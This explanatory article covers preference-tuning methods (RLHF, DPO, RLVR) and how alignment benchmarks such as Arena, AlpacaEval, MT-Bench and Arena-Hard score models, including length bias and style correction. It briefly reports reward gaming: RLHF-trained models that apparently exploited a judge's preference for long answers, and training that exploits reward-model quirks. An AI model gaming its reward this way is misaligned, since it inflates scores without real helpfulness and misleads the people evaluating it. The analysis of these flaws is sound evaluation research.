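# Alignment benchmarks for preference-tuned language models: what they reward and how much breadth they measure

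## Preference tuning and the benchmarks used to judge it

An alignment benchmark is a public test of how well a language model answers ordinary requests after its developers have trained it to give the kind of answer people prefer. Seven such tests appear often in research: Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, WildBench, IFEval and IFBench. Each scores a model's written answers, and developers cite this score as a sign that the model has become more helpful or better at following instructions. How reliable that sign is depends on how the training changed the model and on what the benchmark counts as a good answer.

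### What each stage of training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across roughly five to fifty trillion tokens of web pages, books and code. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge of the world. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions. *Lecture 1* of Nathan Lambert's 2026 course on training language models compares how two models complete an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B fills in George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a version with further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

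Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts that change. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model on them, still by next-token prediction, until it reliably answers prompts. The model learns by imitating good answers, without being shown worse ones for comparison.

Preference tuning adds the worse one. Its raw material is pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark against the better of the two. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The scores have to fit the recorded choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning ratings into odds:

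$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half and a difference of 2 into about 0.88. The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model $\pi$ towards whatever scores well, less a penalty for drifting from the SFT model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

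$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift. Without this penalty, training could exploit quirks of the reward model and push the model's output far from sensible text.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal with no separate reward model. The best solution to the problem above has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z$ depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt, $Z$ cancels. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that developers can compute straight from the pairs:

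$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training starts from the SFT model and raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one. Each pair affects the model strongly at first, then less as the model learns to separate the two answers. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) try to control this effect in *LSC-DPO* by adjusting $\beta$ during training. DPO is much simpler than RLHF and takes much less compute, and Lambert estimates that it achieves roughly 80% or more of what full RLHF does.

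Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a program that checks the model's answer. The program might compare the final number in a maths solution with the known answer, run tests on a piece of code, or count the words in a summary, and it rewards the model if the answer passes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025) describe how the Allen Institute for AI trains its open models with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Other recipes drop or repeat stages.

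### What a preference pair records

Lambert illustrates a preference pair with a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and adds that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff" and calls it basically just physics. An annotator, either a person or another model, marks the first answer as better, and the pair goes into the training data.

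The data then record a prompt, two answers and which one the annotator preferred, but not the reason. The annotator may have wanted the mechanism, been impressed by the technical term, or disliked the slack tone of the other answer, which is vague but not false. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) calls such preferences "undifferentiated" because nobody has to justify the choice or tie it to a criterion. The formulas above have no term for a reason either, so training can pick up anything that tends to separate preferred answers from rejected ones across the dataset. That may be accuracy if the preferred answers are usually more accurate, or length if they are also usually longer. *Olmo 3* reports this problem with length. Some of its pairs set a large model's answer against a small model's, and the large model wrote more. The judge model used for other pairs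 also favoured long answers. The version meant for everyday chat was therefore trained without conversational pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens.

The chosen answer is often only the better of the two on offer, as Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Both answers may be wrong. The model can still learn something useful from comparing them, but it cannot learn from that pair what the right answer was.

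### Scoring answers that have no key

Multiple-choice tests avoid most of this trouble because scoring them only requires comparing a letter with an answer key. MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects, includes a question about American GDP per head in 1850 with four figures to choose from. There is no such key for a short poem about a goldfish, a letter of complaint or a plan for a week in Lisbon. Two good responses may not share a line, so comparing a response with a reference would measure almost nothing.

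Benchmarks use three methods to score answers when there is no answer key. On Arena, people vote between two answers to a prompt they wrote. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench use a judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade or compare other models' answers. IFEval and IFBench use prompts with requirements that a short program can verify, such as that every sentence of a poem about a goldfish begin with the letter g. The program checks this requirement exactly but does not measure the poem's quality.

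### Breadth, knowledge and two readings of a score

Claims for preference tuning tend to be broad. Feuer and colleagues point to papers that claim better instruction following, less harm and sounder reasoning in their abstracts, but whose evidence consists wholly or mainly of scores from judge-model benchmarks. Testing such broad claims requires defining breadth, which can mean at least three things here.

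Breadth can mean many kinds of task. A model that drafts emails, fixes code and explains tax rules is broader than one that only chats. MT-Bench tests for this kind of breadth with 80 questions in eight categories, and Arena-Hard with 500 prompts on many subjects. But ten questions per category cover little of each, and a wide spread of prompts does not guarantee that a rise in the average reflects a wide gain, because better layout alone might raise the score in every category. Feuer and colleagues make the related point that a judge can apply the same criteria to every subject only if the criteria are fairly general, and general criteria tend to be matters of style.

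Breadth can also mean covering many kinds of constraint, such as word limits, required keywords, a set number of paragraphs or a ban on commas. A model may write well on any subject and still exceed every word limit.

The most demanding meaning is transfer, the ability to follow kinds of instruction that were absent from training. A model trained on thirty kinds of constraint can do well on a test of those thirty and still fail on a thirty-first. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built DPO training pairs from 433 of IFEval's prompts and tested on the other 108. The share of prompts that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, followed in full rose from 71.2% to 90.7%. On IFBench, which was not used in this training, the share rose from 26.5% to 32.0%, so some of the skill transferred, but far less than the IFEval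 gain would suggest. Developers can also hold out whole benchmarks, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* did by using some to guide development and keeping others unseen.

Knowledge is separate from all of these. Asked for a three-sentence biography that ends in a question, a model can meet both requirements but get the birthplace wrong, or get every fact right but write five sentences. Knowledge and instruction following can also change separately in training. In *Olmo 3*, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's IFBench score rose from 37.0 after SFT to 68.1 in the final version, while its MMLU score rose from 85.3 to 86.4. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was 69.1 at both stages.

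When a model's score goes up after tuning, the model may now do what people ask over a wider range of requests, or the gain may be confined to the style, format or test material that the training resembled.

The narrow reading appears in *LIMA*, a 2023 paper on training with very few examples, which held that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use. Lambert sums up the reputation this gave preference tuning as "just style transfer". He accepts that the knowledge comes from pretraining, but argues that a base model has far more ability than simple tuning brings out, and that bringing it out is difficult and valuable work. *Olmo 3* goes further and treats preference tuning as a source of gains in capability. More SFT on answers from a stronger model lowered the performance of the Olmo model, but training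 it on the contrast between those same kinds of answers and much worse ones improved its results on a wide range of benchmarks. Many of those benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so the gains are hard to explain as a change of style alone.

Changing the judge, rewording the prompts or introducing a new kind of constraint should help distinguish the two readings, because gains from a broader ability should persist while a narrow effect should shrink or vanish. Tests of knowledge are less decisive than they look. A model could become much better at following all kinds of instructions without learning any new facts, so a flat MMLU score doesn't rule out a broader ability. Both readings can also be true, since one round of training can improve both obedience and layout. Lambert's main concern is over-optimisation of an imperfect proxy in RLHF and generalisation to other tasks in RLVR, so there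 are different reasons to doubt high scores from a judge model and high scores from a checking program.

### Who reports which benchmarks

Papers on new tuning methods still rely on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, all of which date from 2023 or 2024. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested their method on all three in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, and *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (October 2026) used the same three. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) kept AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench and added Evol-Instruct, another set of open-ended prompts. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) combines AlpacaEval 2 with three smaller sets of open-ended prompts. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) still uses text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as the baseline on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Work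 on constraints uses different benchmarks. Li and colleagues report results on IFEval, IFBench and FollowBench, which includes constraints that code cannot check, but on none of the usual chat benchmarks. These few papers may not be representative, but Feuer and colleagues described much the same reliance on judge models in 2024.

Researchers have a decent reason to keep using an established protocol, because it lets them compare a new method with those already tested under it. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* adopts the set-up of SimPO, a tuning method from 2024, and argues that a comparison with SimPO is indirectly a comparison with every method in the SimPO experiments.

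Qu and colleagues also followed the SimPO protocol. They call AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench "standard alignment benchmarks" and report that their method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 6.8% after SFT to 22.7%. This rate estimates the share of prompts on which the model would beat a fixed rival if both wrote equally long answers. They left Arena-Hard out of the main results because OpenAI has retired the judge model that earlier papers used. Before dropping the benchmark, they tried a newer judge, GPT-4.1, on the models that SimPO's developers had released. All eight preference-tuned models scored between 7.7% and 22.4%, below the plain SFT model's 26.4%. The result was the same on a later version of Arena-Hard.

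Qu and colleagues treat this as a reproducibility problem, and a new judge does make the old and new scores hard to compare. But the change of judge does not explain why tuning would lower the score under one judge and raise it under others. If tuning had improved the models broadly, GPT-4.1 should also have scored them higher. Their decision also means that the paper's main results depend on the two benchmarks where tuned models beat the SFT model.

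Developers of the largest models now focus mostly on other benchmarks. In *Lecture 12* of the same course, Lambert divides the history of evaluation into eras, each with benchmarks that reflect what developers were training for at the time. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena belong to the chat era of 2022 and 2023. A multi-skill era followed, with tests of maths, code and precise instruction following (including IFEval), and then an era of hard reasoning problems and tool use. By 2026 the leading benchmarks test whole pieces of professional work. Models repair real software in SWE-bench Verified and do command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench, while GDPval's tasks come from specialists with an average of 14 years in their industry.

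Open technical reports fall between the two camps. In *Olmo 3*, the main results table for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model has 17 rows, mostly for maths, reasoning, code and knowledge. IFEval, IFBench and AlpacaEval 2 have one row each, and AlpacaEval 2 is the only entry under chat. The table does not include MT-Bench or Arena-Hard.

A company's published list of benchmarks does not show everything it measures. According to Lambert, leading laboratories guide development with about 50 priority evaluations and publish results for the public ones at the end. They also still run side-by-side comparisons with human raters to assess qualities that the other tests cannot measure.

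## Ranking by human votes

Arena lets anyone take part in this kind of side-by-side comparison. A visitor types in a request, such as one for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and two anonymous models answer. The visitor can ask the same pair follow-up questions. After the visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both bad", the site shows which models wrote the answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter cast it before seeing the models' names. Visitors can also choose two models and compare them openly, but Arena leaves those votes out of the ranking.

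After a vote, the user can continue the conversation with two new models. LMArena (2025), as Arena called itself until January 2026, explained the procedure when it released 140,000 conversations. Both new models receive the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each receives the earlier answer from its own side of the screen. About 70% of votes were the first in their conversation, though one conversation had 118 votes. Results differed somewhat in later votes, with Google's Gemini models doing worse than in first votes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing better. The drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash was smaller when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model, so later votes partly measure how well a model continues from another model's writing.

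Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from people who came to chat with a single model. It turns 10% of these chats into battles, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Requests in these battles tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and instruction following. Arena found that voters favoured the left-hand answer, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers in the chat. It now estimates both biases and removes them from the ratings. Arena also discards votes on prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, votes on surplus copies of the most repeated prompts, and votes from users whose choices look arbitrary. The repeated prompts account for around 10% of all votes.

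### From votes to ratings

Chess players' Elo ratings change after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. Arena instead fits all its ratings at once to all the votes, using the Bradley-Terry model. The formula is the one used to train reward models, except that each language model has a single strength $\beta$ instead of a score for every answer:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

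The published rating $R$ is $\beta$ rescaled so that one unit becomes about 174 points and the numbers look like chess ratings.

Arena finds the strengths by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possibilities. Each battle is a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The regression chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. With those strengths, the formula predicts each model's actual number of wins. A model that wins half its battles against strong rivals therefore gets a higher rating than one that wins half against weak rivals. Arena shows visitors highly rated models and models with uncertain ratings more often than others, and according to LMArena's leaderboard policy, the regression reweights the votes to compensate.

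Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating changes none of them. To keep the scale steady, Arena's 2025 analysis fixed the rating of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and rated the others relative to it.

On 22 November 2026 Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. From the gap of 7 points, the predicted chance that Carbon wins a battle between them is

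$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-7/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.9605} \approx 0.510$$

In 1,000 battles that end in a choice, Carbon would win about 510 and Argon about 490. The model in fifteenth place, Muse Spark 1.2, had 1,493 points, and Carbon would beat it about 55% of the time. Even against Granite 4.1 8B, a small open model with 1,305 points, Carbon would win only 78% of the time. Voters would prefer the small model's answer in the other 22%, presumably because many requests are easy enough for both models that voters choose by taste.

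Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 joined the text leaderboard in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and in November they scored 1,503 and 1,502. Either Fable 5.1 is no better at what visitors ask for, or visitors can't see the improvement in an ordinary exchange.

Ratings this close have overlapping margins of error. Since November 2025, Arena has therefore shown a range next to each model's rank, from the best to the worst position the margins allow. Models whose ranges overlap count as tied.

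### Taking style out of the ratings

Voters see layout as well as content, and Arena tries to correct for it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, began with a puzzle about the rankings of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience of them suggested. The three researchers added four terms for style to the regression:

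$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Each $z$ measures how much the two answers differ in one respect: length, headings, lists or bold text. Each $\gamma$ is the weight of that difference in the votes. The regression estimates these weights together with the strengths. For length, $z$ is the difference in tokens divided by the sum, so 20 extra tokens give $z \approx 0.02$ when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but $z \approx 0.33$ when they have 20 and 40.

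With a hypothetical length weight of 0.5, an answer twice as long as its rival would win 54% of the time between two equally strong models, an advantage worth about 29 rating points. Without the style terms, the rating of a model that habitually wrote twice as much as its rivals would include those points. The regression can separate the effect of length from that of strength because answer lengths vary from one battle to the next. If a model wins more often when it writes more than usual, the length term captures that effect.

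In the real data, length had by far the largest effect, and the ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose, and on hard prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The correction works only for features that someone has measured, so it doesn't remove the effects of flattery or a warm or confident tone. LMArena extended the method to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but there are always more features that could be added.

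The correction can also remove credit for real quality. Showing the working makes a maths answer longer and often better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and give nearly the same example. Their data are observational, so they cannot separate voters' liking for length itself from their liking for better answers that happen to be longer. They hoped to settle the question with randomised trials. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena found that voters reacted to style differently in web search than in ordinary chat, so it went back to uncorrected ratings for search.

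The corrected rating is still better than the uncorrected one for judging preference tuning, because a model that has only learned to write longer answers with more headings should gain little in the corrected rating. However, the corrected rating may rise without any improvement in content if tuning has made the model sound more confident.

### Who votes and what they ask

Arena describes its voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, without giving numbers. Voters choose whether to take part and what to ask, so the overall rating averages over whatever they want from a chatbot. In the data from spring and summer 2025, requests came in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half of the requests were in English.

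This gives Arena a variety that no fixed list of prompts can match, and new requests arrive every day. But nobody designs the mix, so a model can gain many points from common, easy requests and few from rare, difficult ones. Voters can also judge only what they notice. Somebody who asks about a drug interaction may not know which of two fluent answers is wrong. In July 2026, Arena launched a separate ranking that takes factual accuracy into account.

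Arena also publishes ratings for single categories, such as coding, maths, creative writing and instruction following. Hard Prompts, one of the broader categories, covers about a third of requests. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) lists seven criteria for it, including whether a prompt is for something specific, needs knowledge of a field, has several parts and requires technical accuracy.

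A language model sorts the prompts into categories, and the choice of model affects the result. The share of prompts labelled as instruction following dropped sharply in 2025, mostly because Arena had replaced its classifier, Llama 3 70B, with DeepSeek V3, which applied the label more strictly. The category also measures instruction following only loosely, because visitors vote for the answer they prefer. An answer that breaks a word limit can still win if the voter doesn't count the words.

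In November 2025 Arena added a stricter selection called Expert, which contains 5.5% of prompts, chosen for specificity and depth of reasoning. On the same day it introduced eight occupational leaderboards, covering software, writing and language, science, entertainment and sport, business and finance, mathematics, law and government, and medicine.

Models with similar overall ratings can have quite different Expert ratings. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis of data from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 on general prompts and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,465. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok scored 1,440. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Grok would win just over half of the general battles between them, while Opus would win about 65% of the expert ones.

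That analysis covered 139 models and compared each one's expert rating with the rating predicted from its general rating. At the median, models that reason at length before answering scored 15 points above the prediction, and the others scored 9 points below. Google's small open Gemma models scored 33 to 70 points below. Their pleasant conversational manner may have raised their ratings more among general visitors than among people with harder questions, although small models would struggle with hard questions anyway.

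A developer who wants to claim a broad gain from tuning should look for a rise in the Expert rating and across the occupational fields, because a rise in the overall rating alone could come from casual chat. Even a rise in every field might only reflect better layout. The categories also do not separate the kinds of instruction a model was trained on from new ones, so they cannot be used to test whether gains transfer.

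An answer can win a battle without being good. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk based on Arena's own data, Gostev (2026) counted how often voters rejected both answers in battles between the top 25 models. The share fell from between 17% and 20% before reasoning models appeared to about 9% in the latest period. In mathematics it started at 25% to 27% and fell a great deal, but it fell less in creative writing and in expert questions on medicine, finance and law. Gostev notes that the comparison over time is rough because people now ask harder questions and expect more. Still, the uneven improvement suggests that overall ratings can rise steadily while progress in some subjects is slow.

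Averaging over voters may also hide differences. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in an early Arena dataset. With Bradley-Terry ratings, the correlation between a person's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.04. The researchers conclude that aggregate rankings do not capture most users' preferences.

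Tastes surely differ, but the votes in this study can't show by how much. The average person wrote 59 different prompts, and the dataset had 20 models, so a typical model may have appeared only about six times in one person's battles. Luck plays a large part in a ranking based on so few battles. With Elo ratings, where a single vote can move a model by no more than 32 points, the average correlation on the same votes rose to 0.43.

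### Predicting the votes

A new model needs days of voting before it has a reliable rating. On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which produces a provisional rating in under an hour. It uses a reward model trained on millions of past Arena votes.

To rate a new model, Arena has it answer prompts from live battles that another model has already answered. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability, so a single vote might be split 0.7 to 0.3. These fractional votes go into the usual rating calculation along with the human votes on other models. Arena labels the result an AutoEval score and updates it once enough people have voted.

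To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released later. The resulting ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and most of the scores fell well within the live margins of error. Arena also checked how often AutoEval picked the better of two models, among more than 40 models. It was right more than 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when the gap exceeded 15.

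These are good results for a quick forecast, but they help less in ranking the top models, where the two leaders in November were 7 points apart. A high correlation is also easier to reach when the models range from weak to strong, because most pairs are then easy to order.

The correlation shows that AutoEval agrees with voters, but not that its judgments are correct. The reward model can learn voters' preference for length or a confident tone, and it can learn to overlook the kinds of error they miss. Arena says its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading language models used as judges, so it may also reproduce voters' weaknesses more closely.

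Past votes also go out of date. Arena reports that people's idea of a good answer keeps changing, and that training has to balance the many old votes against recent ones. Predictions are probably least reliable for a model whose style few earlier models shared, but a model tuned on similar preference data has already been trained toward what this kind of scorer rewards.

### Votes during ordinary use

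People who visit Arena to compare models may behave differently from people who simply want an answer. SEAL Showdown, a rival ranking from the data-labelling company Scale AI, collects votes from people who are already chatting with a model. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how users talk to any model they like in Scale's own app, which occasionally offers them a comparison that they can decline before seeing any answer. One answer comes from the model they were using and the other from a different model, with both names hidden until the vote. Scale fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with corrections for length, formatting and loading time.

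Scale gives far more detail about its voters than Arena does. About 89% have a college degree, their median age is 31, and the largest groups live in Asia and North America. Each person may have only one account, and people with fewer than 20 battles cast about 95% of the votes, so a handful of enthusiasts cannot dominate the ranking. The voters are hardly a cross-section of the public, though. Scale Labs calls them annotators and took their professions from their résumés, which suggests that many came to Scale for work.

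Users' requests are mostly questions, small talk and writing tasks. Coding makes up 12.4% and reasoning 4.0%, and most prompts need no more than a school or undergraduate education. Length mattered a great deal here too. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won only 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. When Scale corrected for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale suspects that they read the delay as a sign of careful thought, but allows that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

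Extra reasoning helped much less on Scale AI's Showdown than on Arena's expert prompts. On difficult requests, versions of Claude that reason before answering beat those that don't, but such requests were too rare to affect the ranking. By March 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.2 shared first place on Showdown with Gemini 3 Flash, while GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning ranked eleventh.

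## Scoring by a judge model

Human votes take days to collect, so a developer cannot use them to compare ten versions of a model in an afternoon. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and WildBench use a judge model instead of human voters. In each benchmark, the model under test answers a fixed list of prompts, and the judge grades the answers or compares them with another model's. In 2024 a run cost between $5 and $20. The results depend on the prompts, the instructions to the judge and the formula that turns verdicts into a score.

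### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents MT-Bench, a set of 80 handwritten questions, with ten each on writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up, to test whether a model can keep up a conversation. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In another, the model is given $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and has to find $f(2)$, then find an $x$ that makes $f(x)$ zero. Since $f(2) = 0$, a model that gets the first part right already has the answer to the second.

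The judge, GPT-4, grades one model's answer at a time. Its prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and calls for a brief explanation followed by a grade from 1 to 10. Depth and detail are easier to show in a long answer. For the follow-up question, GPT-4 receives the whole conversation and grades the last answer. The benchmark score is the average of all 160 grades, so raising one grade from 6 to 8 adds 0.0125 to the score.

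The judge needs different instructions for maths, because GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a problem it could solve. It correctly calculated a bookshop bill of $280 when asked to solve the problem itself, but when shown two answers, $115 and $295, it approved the $295. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 solve such problems first and gave it the solution as a reference while it judged. In a test on ten maths questions, this cut the wrong answers it accepted from 14 to 3 out of 20.

 

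To check the judge against people, Zheng and colleagues had 58 expert-level labellers, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. On the opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4's grades matched a person's choice 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 60% and 63%. The six models ranged from the untuned LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many comparisons were easy. For closely matched models, GPT-4's agreement with people fell to about 70%.

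A training experiment in the same paper shows that MT-Bench scores can stay almost flat while a model's knowledge, as measured by MMLU, improves. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 selected conversations raised LLaMA-7B's MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on the full collection, which had 77 times as many tokens, gave 6.00 on MT-Bench and 47.1 on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a style that GPT-4 prefers.

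The scale also leaves little room to distinguish models better than GPT-4, which averaged 8.99 in 2023, about one point below the maximum.

### AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval uses comparisons instead of grades. Its 805 prompts come from five existing datasets and resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. They average 165 characters, and one is a question about the capital of Australia.

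Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how the second version works. A stored set of answers by GPT-4 Turbo serves as the baseline, and GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It reads the baseline's answer and the tested model's answer in random order and gives a probability $p_x$ that the tested model's answer to prompt $x$ is better. The win rate is the average over all prompts:

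$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{x} p_x$$

With only three prompts and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the win rate would be 56.7%. The baseline scores 50% against itself.

A judge model can be asked only to pick the better answer, with no explanation required. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judge models, includes a prompt of this kind adapted from AlpacaFarm, the research project that AlpacaEval grew out of.

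The first version of AlpacaEval used the much weaker text-davinci-003 as its baseline. *Self-Judge* (2024) lists results on both versions. The June 2023 GPT-4 model scored 93.8% on the first and 15.8% on the second. Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 92.7% and 13.9%, and Yi-34B-Chat scored 94.1% and 29.7%. All three models beat the weaker baseline more than 90% of the time, which hid Yi-34B-Chat's large lead over the other two.

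### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's judge strongly favoured long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%, and it fell to 22.9% when they told the model to be concise. They therefore set out to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

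Their method is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three things:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model and $b$ is the baseline. The model term is the general difference in quality between them. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_m$ measures how much length affects the verdict. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so each additional paragraph has less effect. In the prompt term, $\gamma_x$ is the prompt's difficulty, and the $\psi$ coefficients let difficulty affect the two models differently.

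Dubois and colleagues first estimate the regression's 805 values of $\gamma_x$ from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then hold those values fixed and estimate the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

If the answers are equally long, $\ell_m - \ell_b = 0$ and the length term disappears. Averaging what remains gives the length-controlled win rate:

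$$\text{LC win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.6 and $\phi_m = 1$, and there are only two prompts. On both, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. The prompt term is +0.4 on the first prompt and −0.4 on the second.

| | Sum with length | Predicted win | Sum without length | Predicted win |
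|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.56 | 63.7% | −0.20 | 45.0% |
| Second prompt | −0.24 | 44.1% | −1.00 | 26.9% |
| Average | | 53.9% | | 36.0% |

The model appears to beat the baseline, but the regression attributes that lead to length. The 36.0% is a prediction, made without shortening any answers or consulting the judge again, and it depends on the regression having separated length from quality correctly. Separating them is difficult if a model always writes far more than the baseline, because $\tanh$ is then close to 1 on every prompt and the length term looks like a constant advantage in quality.

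Dubois and colleagues also guard against a developer cutting off a model's poor answers so that the regression attributes the losses to their short length. They put a mild penalty on $\phi_m$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. Claude 2.1's win rate still rose from 25.3% to 30.3% when the model was told to give more detail. Some of that gain may be fair, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information.

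The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

### How Arena-Hard selects and scores its prompts

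Arena-Hard also compares each answer with a baseline model's, but on harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then used a clustering algorithm to group the rest by meaning into 4,000 topics.

GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, the same qualities that define Arena's Hard Prompts category. The greeting "Yo, what up my brother" scored zero. A question asking who was president of the United States in 1975 scored four, and a request for a program that counts the faces in every frame of a video scored seven. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five. From the more than 500 topics that remained, they chose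 250 at random and took two prompts from each.

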